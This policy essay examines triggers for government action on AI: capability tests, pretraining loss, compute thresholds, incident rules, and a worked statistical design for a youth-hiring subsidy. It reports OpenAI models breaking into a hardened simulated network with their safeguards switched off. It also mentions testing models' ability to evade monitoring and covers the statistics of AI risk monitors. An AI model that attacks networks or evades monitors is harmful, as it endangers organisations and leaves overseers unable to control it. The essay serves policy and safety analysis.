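Some abilities are hard to test however much a company spends. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is useful evidence that models still lack judgment, but it depends on a few people's opinions, and a company under pressure could find more generous graders.

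The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, gives a much clearer result. The two OpenAI models broke into a hardened, simulated company network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. The institute says this supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". Under one definition, a model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

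A change from never succeeding to always succeeding needs little statistical analysis. But the test may not closely resemble a real attack. The network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Real companies with alert security teams would probably be harder to break into.

A test with only two outcomes also gives little warning. A company relying on this network alone would have seen no sign of danger until a model could already complete it. Partial scores, such as how far each model got into the network, could have triggered the cheaper safeguards earlier.

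### Pretraining loss as an alarm

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as an indicator that doesn't run out of difficult questions. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as a series of common limits. Each company would promise not to cross the next limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a promise is an if-then commitment with loss as the indicator.

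Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If AI companies had set thresholds 0.1 apart in loss, they would have had four and a half years to prepare for each one at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new rate.

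The break looks real, but its size is uncertain. METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The data cover thirteen models over about four years, which leaves few points on either side of a break, and the analysts chose its date because it fitted those points best. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small.

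A CUSUM set to the old trend would have detected a change this large quickly, but it could not have identified the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default should be an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the fast decline may slow down again, but if AI is producing the improvements, the decline may continue or get faster.

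Loss also misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, according to the blog.

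A trigger based on loss would therefore have stayed off during the previous acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and had too little early data on another test to reliably detect a change in trend.

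In 2026 the opposite happened, and loss broke from its trend while the capability indices did not. METR hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment risks of its own. He would combine tests of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and the share of AI development that AI does. This covers more of the danger but brings back all the measurement problems described above. A sudden change in loss could still be a good reason to run those tests early, since running them is much less burdensome than a pause.

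### Training compute as a trigger

Laws mostly rely on a simpler indicator, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, and it stays the same even if the model underperforms on a test.

| Law | Threshold | Who else is covered or exempt | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission can add models below the line, and developers can contest their inclusion | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents |
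| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, including later training | The fullest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and a report on each new model, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | A similar revenue condition | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so it is comparable with California's definition.

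Some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore fell below California's threshold for frontier models. Anthropic is probably still covered, because "most" implies that at least one of its models used more than 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest, Mythos and Fable, did. But the law's requirement to report on each new model would not apply to the smaller ones. The law would not cover another company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶, even if they were just as capable. European rules would still cover a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

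This gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, nearly falling below the European threshold too. The European Commission can adjust its threshold, and California requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, though the legislature would have to adopt them.

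A compute threshold can also flag the wrong model. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, and it had a lower loss than o3, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index while o3 scored 149. A threshold set between the two models' compute would probably have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model.

Lowering the compute threshold would catch more capable models, but also more harmless ones. That is acceptable if companies only have to run tests and publish the results, which costs a large company little. A lower threshold would be a poor basis for banning a release. Compute is most useful for deciding who has to test their models, and the test results can then determine who needs safeguards.

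Verifying training compute is another difficulty. Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so regulators relying on them could have placed models on the wrong side of a compute threshold. backslashN also worries that proposed international agreements to monitor only large computing clusters could miss dangerous models, which might not need such clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established.

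### Triggers based on incidents

A government can also wait for an incident before it acts. An incident is more convincing than a test score, but harm may already have occurred. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria for when countries should alert each other. Stolen model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model would justify an alert immediately, before anyone had confirmed harm. Near misses could also justify one if they revealed a risk that other developers share.

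Existing laws can miss serious incidents by requiring confirmed harm. California, for example, counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The developer would know about the theft but might never learn what the thieves did with the model.

Rules applied to one incident at a time can also miss harms that appear only across many incidents, such as large-scale manipulation. Companies can detect these harms only if they pool their data and define incidents the same way. Even that may not be enough, because some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them.

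## A worked design for a hiring trigger

Suppose Congress wants a trigger that responds to a fall in young people's hiring like the one Massenkoff and McCrory reported. The indicator is the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the government's household survey who start a job in an AI-exposed occupation each month. If that number is normally 100, with a standard deviation of 10, a 10 percent fall is one standard deviation. The counts, the dollar amounts and the assumed frequency of real falls are all illustrative.

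### Three actions and the evidence each needs

The designer should choose the actions first, because their costs determine how much evidence the trigger has to gather.

| Action | Cost | Loss it would avert | Probability needed | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid study and fuller data | $200 million | $2 billion | 10% that hiring has fallen | CUSUM alarm |
| Wage subsidy for first jobs | $250 million a month | $350 million a month | 71% that hiring has fallen | Alarm confirmed by separate data |
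| Levy on AI use | $15 billion | $20 billion | 75% that hiring has fallen because of AI | Confirmed alarm, evidence on the cause, and a vote in Congress |

The subsidy pays employers $5,000 for each of 50,000 first jobs a month. If hiring has really fallen, each month of delay loses $100 million, which is the harm the subsidy would have prevented minus its cost. If hiring has not fallen, and officials take 20 months to discover the mistake and end the subsidy, they waste $5 billion. The study is worth funding on much weaker evidence than the subsidy is, because the subsidy can't start without the study, and 20 months of a useful subsidy are worth $2 billion.

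The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) proposes much of what the study could include: questions about AI use in the household survey, hiring data from companies such as ADP and LinkedIn, and a committee of economists to analyse the results. Congress has already directed the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on jobs, according to the foundation's *Improving federal survey data collection on AI's workforce impacts*. The government should sign the agreements for hiring data before any alarm, since the subsidy depends on them.

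### Setting the limit by cost

SAS, a statistical software company, lists economic design as one of three standard ways to set up a CUSUM. The designer chooses the limit h that makes false alarms and delay cheapest in total:

expected cost per month ≈ F/A₀ + r × D × A₁

F is the harm done by a false alarm, and A₀ is the average number of months between false alarms. D is the harm done by each month of delay, r is the chance that a real fall begins in a given month, and A₁ is the average number of months the rule takes to detect it.

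Let D = 1 stand for $100 million, and suppose a real fall begins about once in ten years, so r = 1/120. The study then has F = 2. The subsidy would have F = 50 if an alarm alone could start it. With the allowance k = 0.5 and a 10 percent fall, the sums are:

- **F = 2, h = 4:** 2/336 + 8.4/120 = 0.006 + 0.070 = 0.076
- **F = 2, h = 5:** 2/930 + 10.4/120 = 0.002 + 0.087 = 0.089
- **F = 50, h = 4:** 50/336 + 8.4/120 = 0.149 + 0.070 = 0.219
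- **F = 50, h = 5:** 50/930 + 10.4/120 = 0.054 + 0.087 = 0.140

The lower limit costs less for the study, and the higher limit costs less for the subsidy. The two limits cost the same when F is about 9, or $900 million.

A designer can also look beyond these two limits. The run lengths in this table come from SAS.

| Limit h | Months between false alarms | Months to detect a 10% fall | Monthly cost, F = 2 | Monthly cost, F = 50 |
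|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 0.070 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 0.076 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 0.089 | 0.140 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 0.104 | 0.123 |

The cheapest limit is about 3 for the study and 6 for the subsidy. A shortcut comes from an approximation for run lengths that David Siegmund published in 1985, and that *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) also uses. For k = 0.5 and a shift of one standard deviation, it puts the cheapest limit at

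h ≈ ln(F ÷ 4rD) − 1.17.

This gives a best limit of 2.9 for F = 2 and 6.1 for F = 50. Weighting false alarms ten times as heavily raises the best limit by 2.3 and adds less than five months of delay.

The table assumes that each month's error is independent, which probably isn't true of the household survey. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an example in which half of each month's deviation carries over to the next, and the time between false alarms drops from 200 observations to 38. If false alarms came five times as often as the table shows, the effect on cost would be the same as raising the study's F from 2 to 10. The monthly cost would then be 0.138 with h = 3, 0.100 with h = 4 and 0.097 with h = 5. A limit of 4 is therefore sensible for the study, because its cost is close to the lowest whether or not the errors are independent.

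The frequency and size of real falls are harder to know. The next table shows the value of F above which h = 5 results in a lower loss than h = 4, assuming that a fall twice as large does twice as much harm each month.

| True fall in job starts | One real fall in 20 years | One in 10 years | One in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 25 | 49 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| 20% | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The case for the lower limit is stronger when hiring falls more often, because delay then matters more often. It is also stronger when the falls are small, because raising h from 4 to 5 delays detection of a 5 percent fall by 11 months but of a 10 percent fall by only two. Every number in the table lies between the study's F of 2 and the subsidy's F of 50, so for either one Congress could choose between these two limits without settling how often hiring really falls or by how much.

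### Confirming an alarm with separate data

An alarm at h = 4 could start the study, and officials could then decide on the subsidy by checking hiring in a payroll company's records for the next three months, rather than by relying on a very high limit. Using records from the months before the alarm would be quicker, but a brief hiring pause would show up in both sources, and the subsidy is meant for a lasting fall.

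Suppose the payroll test confirms 10 percent of false alarms and 90 percent of real 10 percent falls. If the test doesn't confirm an alarm, the CUSUM restarts from zero. False alarms start the study about every 28 years, and one in ten leads to the subsidy, so the subsidy starts by mistake about every 280 years. A real 10 percent fall takes 8.4 months to detect and three to confirm. Allowing for restarts, the average delay before the subsidy is (8.4 + 3) ÷ 0.9, or 12.7 months.

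| True fall | Average wait for the study | Chance that the first test misses it | Average wait for the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 months | 50% | 59 months |
| 10% | 8.4 months | 10% | 12.7 months |
| 20% | 3.3 months | Under 0.1% | 6.3 months |

The first row is a serious weakness, because the true fall is probably smaller than the 14 percent that Massenkoff and McCrory estimated. The study can fund a survey four times as large, which would halve the chance errors. If the government kept the larger survey going after a failed test, the average wait for the subsidy after a 5 percent fall would drop from 59 months to about 41. But any error in the old baseline would then matter twice as much.

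Confirmation also raises the probability that an activation is justified. With a real fall every 120 months and a false alarm every 336, about 74 percent of alarms are real, barely above the 71 percent required to justify the subsidy. Among confirmed alarms, 96 percent are real. If real falls came only once in 50 years, 36 percent of alarms and 83 percent of confirmed alarms would be real, so the subsidy would be justified only after confirmation.

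A designer could make false activations equally rare with the survey alone by raising h to about 6.3. The average delay would be almost the same, at 12.9 months. Separate data are more useful when something is wrong with the survey. If the survey's baseline is too high by a quarter of a standard deviation and the payroll baseline is accurate, the survey-only rule gives a false alarm about every 24 years, while the two-stage rule starts the subsidy by mistake about every 64 years.

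Another series from the same survey would not give this protection. If the survey happens to reach too few newly hired young people one month, job starts among young people will look low and youth unemployment may look high. Suppose each series has a 5 percent chance of a false reading. When one gives a false reading, the chance that the other does too would be 5 percent if their errors were independent, about 24 percent if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and about 49 percent if the correlation were 0.8.

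Series from the same survey also share its methods. In November 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed how it weights responses, which made the standard error of the national unemployment rate 6 percent larger than usual. A mistake in the weights could affect job starts and unemployment together. Payroll records avoid that problem, but if the survey and payroll measures use the same list of exposed occupations, errors in the list will distort both.

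### What bounds from AI risk monitoring assume

Researchers who monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour face the same tradeoff, and some have derived mathematical limits on both errors. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that estimates an AI system's underlying risk from its behaviour and responds when the estimate crosses a threshold. If the threshold is d above the normal average and the estimate has variance v, the chance of a false alarm at any step is at most

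½ × e^(−d²/2v).

For a threshold three standard deviations above normal, the upper bound on the chance of a false alarm is 0.56 percent, about four times the exact figure of 0.13 percent. The bound assumes that the estimate follows a stable bell curve when nothing is wrong. Banerjee and Raju advise measuring the baseline separately for each system, but the baseline for hiring is hard to measure after a pandemic.

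Their bound on the average delay is

Δ ÷ [(1 − a)γ − 0.8σ].

Here Δ is the distance from the starting estimate to the new risk level, γ is how far that level lies beyond the threshold, a is the share of each deviation that carries over to the next step, and σ is the typical random movement per step. With Δ = 6, γ = 4, a = 0.5 and σ = 1, the average delay is at most 5 steps. The bound exists only if the denominator is positive, so γ must exceed 1.6 in this example, or 8 if a = 0.9. It therefore does not cover shifts that barely cross the threshold, the kind a weak indicator is likely to produce.

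The delay bound also assumes that the new trend in risk is known as soon as it begins. A hiring trigger has to detect the change from the data, so the CUSUM's run lengths are a better guide to the trigger's delay.

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) studies risk monitoring with a limited budget for checking cases. Its false-alarm guarantee covers every level of risk that counts as safe, and a hiring trigger could do the same. Suppose Congress considers a 2.5 percent fall harmless. With h = 4, such a fall would set off an alarm after 77 months on average, although the nominal interval between false alarms is 335 months. Restoring that interval would require raising h to about 6.5, and a 10 percent fall would then take 13 months to detect. Congress therefore needs to specify the largest fall it will ignore.

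### What the law should fix in advance

The law should fix the list of occupations, the age range, the baseline, the formula and the computer code. If the baseline covers the 60 months from 2015 to 2019, its average would typically be off by only 0.13 standard deviations due to chance, compared with 0.29 for a single year. But hiring may have changed since 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, so Congress should check before voting whether the trigger would fire immediately.

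Definitions will need revising as AI and occupations change. A panel of economists could propose changes every two years, and the government could publish the old and new versions side by side for a year. Doing this would have exposed the discrepancy in the revised ADP estimates. No revision should take effect while the CUSUM is above 2 (half its limit) or during a confirmation test, because officials could otherwise avoid an alarm by changing the definition.

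The Bureau of Labor Statistics is the obvious body to calculate the indicator, but its independence is not secure. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in 2025 after a disappointing jobs report (Fortune, 2025). The law could require the Bureau to publish the result every month, along with the code and anonymised data, so that outside economists can repeat the calculation. A second body, such as the Congressional Budget Office, should run the payroll test, so that an administration would have to interfere with both bodies to suppress an alarm.

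The law also needs a rule for missing data. Someone counts as starting a job only if the survey interviewed them in two consecutive months, so the missed survey of October 2025 removed the readings for both October and November. Rodgers's *A Missing Piece* examines how the government shutdown affected the survey's ability to follow people from month to month. A simple rule is to leave the CUSUM unchanged when a reading is missing, which delays detection but can't cause an alarm. If more than three readings in a row are missing, the payroll series could start the study instead. Payroll data make a practical backup because firms can supply them late. In a Bluesky post quoted by Fortune, McEntarfer noted that the Bureau could still collect October's payroll data after the shutdown but could not conduct the household survey retroactively.

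The trigger should expire after five years unless Congress renews it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures false alarms by the chance that a monitor ever flags a safe piece of text, and an expiry date makes a similar measure possible here. Over five years, there is about a 16 percent chance that a false alarm starts the study and under a 2 percent chance that one starts the subsidy. However, a 5 percent fall would often not start the subsidy before the law expired. Payments that have begun should continue past the expiry date, so that opponents can't end them by letting the law lapse.

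### Firms that can influence the numbers

Employers' own explanations would make a poor indicator. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs whether automation contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in about a year, and none said it had, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). But the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

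The two counts cover different places and kinds of job cut, and New York's employers may not have understood the question. A public announcement and an official form also create different incentives. A New York bill would make it expensive for employers to admit that AI caused a layoff, because they would have to give workers replaced by AI a 90-day transition period with pay or retraining. Under a law that takes effect in July 2027, California will publish quarterly totals of job losses that employers attribute to technology. Those totals will be useful for research, but a levy tied to them would give employers a reason to attribute fewer losses to technology.

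Counting job starts avoids this problem, but employers who expect a subsidy may postpone hiring until it begins. If they postponed one hire in ten, the indicator would fall by one standard deviation, enough to set off the trigger in about eight months even if nothing else in the economy changed. The law could remove the incentive to wait during the confirmation test by also paying for hires made since the alarm, at a cost of about $750 million. To discourage earlier delays too, it could pay for hires made since the CUSUM was last at zero, which Bourazas gives as an estimate of when a change began. That could cost more than $2 billion.

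Employers could also retitle a job to move it onto the list of exposed occupations and claim the subsidy, so auditors would need to compare the duties of subsidised jobs with their titles. The levy would give companies the opposite incentive, to make hiring look healthy or AI look irrelevant. This matters because the Labor Department has signed agreements for jobs data with many large technology companies, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Some of those companies would presumably pay the levy. Their data should be open to audit, and the law should not let a company withdraw its data when an alarm is near.

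The household survey is harder to manipulate because the people who answer it gain nothing by misreporting a new job. That is a strong reason to keep it as the main indicator despite its noise. But Axios reports that its response rates have been falling. If a fifth fewer young people responded, the average delay in detecting a 10 percent fall would rise from 8.4 months to about 10.

### Fixed rules and official judgment

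Supporters of fixed rules worry that officials will hesitate, protect themselves from blame or wait for an election. Congress, for example, acted too late with its emergency unemployment benefits of 1991 and 2002. Supporters of discretion point out that a formula leaves out facts its designers did not anticipate. Automatic payments based on the Sahm rule would have gone out by mistake in 2024.

A limited power to override would allow for such cases. Suppose the Secretary of Labor may delay a confirmed subsidy once, for three months, after publishing a specific reason. If hiring has fallen, the delay causes 3 units of harm. If it has not, and the extra months reveal the mistake, the delay prevents 50 units. Delaying is worthwhile when the chance of a false alarm is above 3 ÷ 53, or about 6 percent. The usual chance after confirmation is about 4 percent, so the secretary should not delay routinely,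 but modest evidence of a measurement problem would justify a delay. A twelve-month delay would require a 19 percent chance of a false alarm.

The secretary should not be able to block the study, because it costs little and an official who doubts the alarm should want better data. The secretary also should not be able to start the subsidy without a confirmed alarm, since an administration could then use the subsidy to hand out money before an election.

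The levy needs more judgment because no formula can settle whether AI caused the fall. With a 96 percent chance that hiring has fallen, the levy is worthwhile only if the chance that AI caused the fall exceeds 0.75 ÷ 0.96, or 78 percent. The panel of economists could publish its estimate within six months of a confirmed alarm, and Congress could commit to a vote soon afterwards. Congress might still vote the levy down for bad reasons, but an automatic levy would make the panel's estimate a $15 billion decision, and companies and unions would fight over who sat on the panel.

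Fixing the rule still leaves some discretion, because someone has to choose F, D and r. A government that dislikes the subsidy could exaggerate the cost of a false alarm, and one that likes it could exaggerate the harm of delay. The shortcut for h limits how much they gain from this, since doubling F raises the best limit by only 0.7 and delays detection of a 10 percent fall by about six weeks. Choosing the wrong baseline or list of occupations could do much more damage, so Congress should pay more attention to those choices than to the exact limit.
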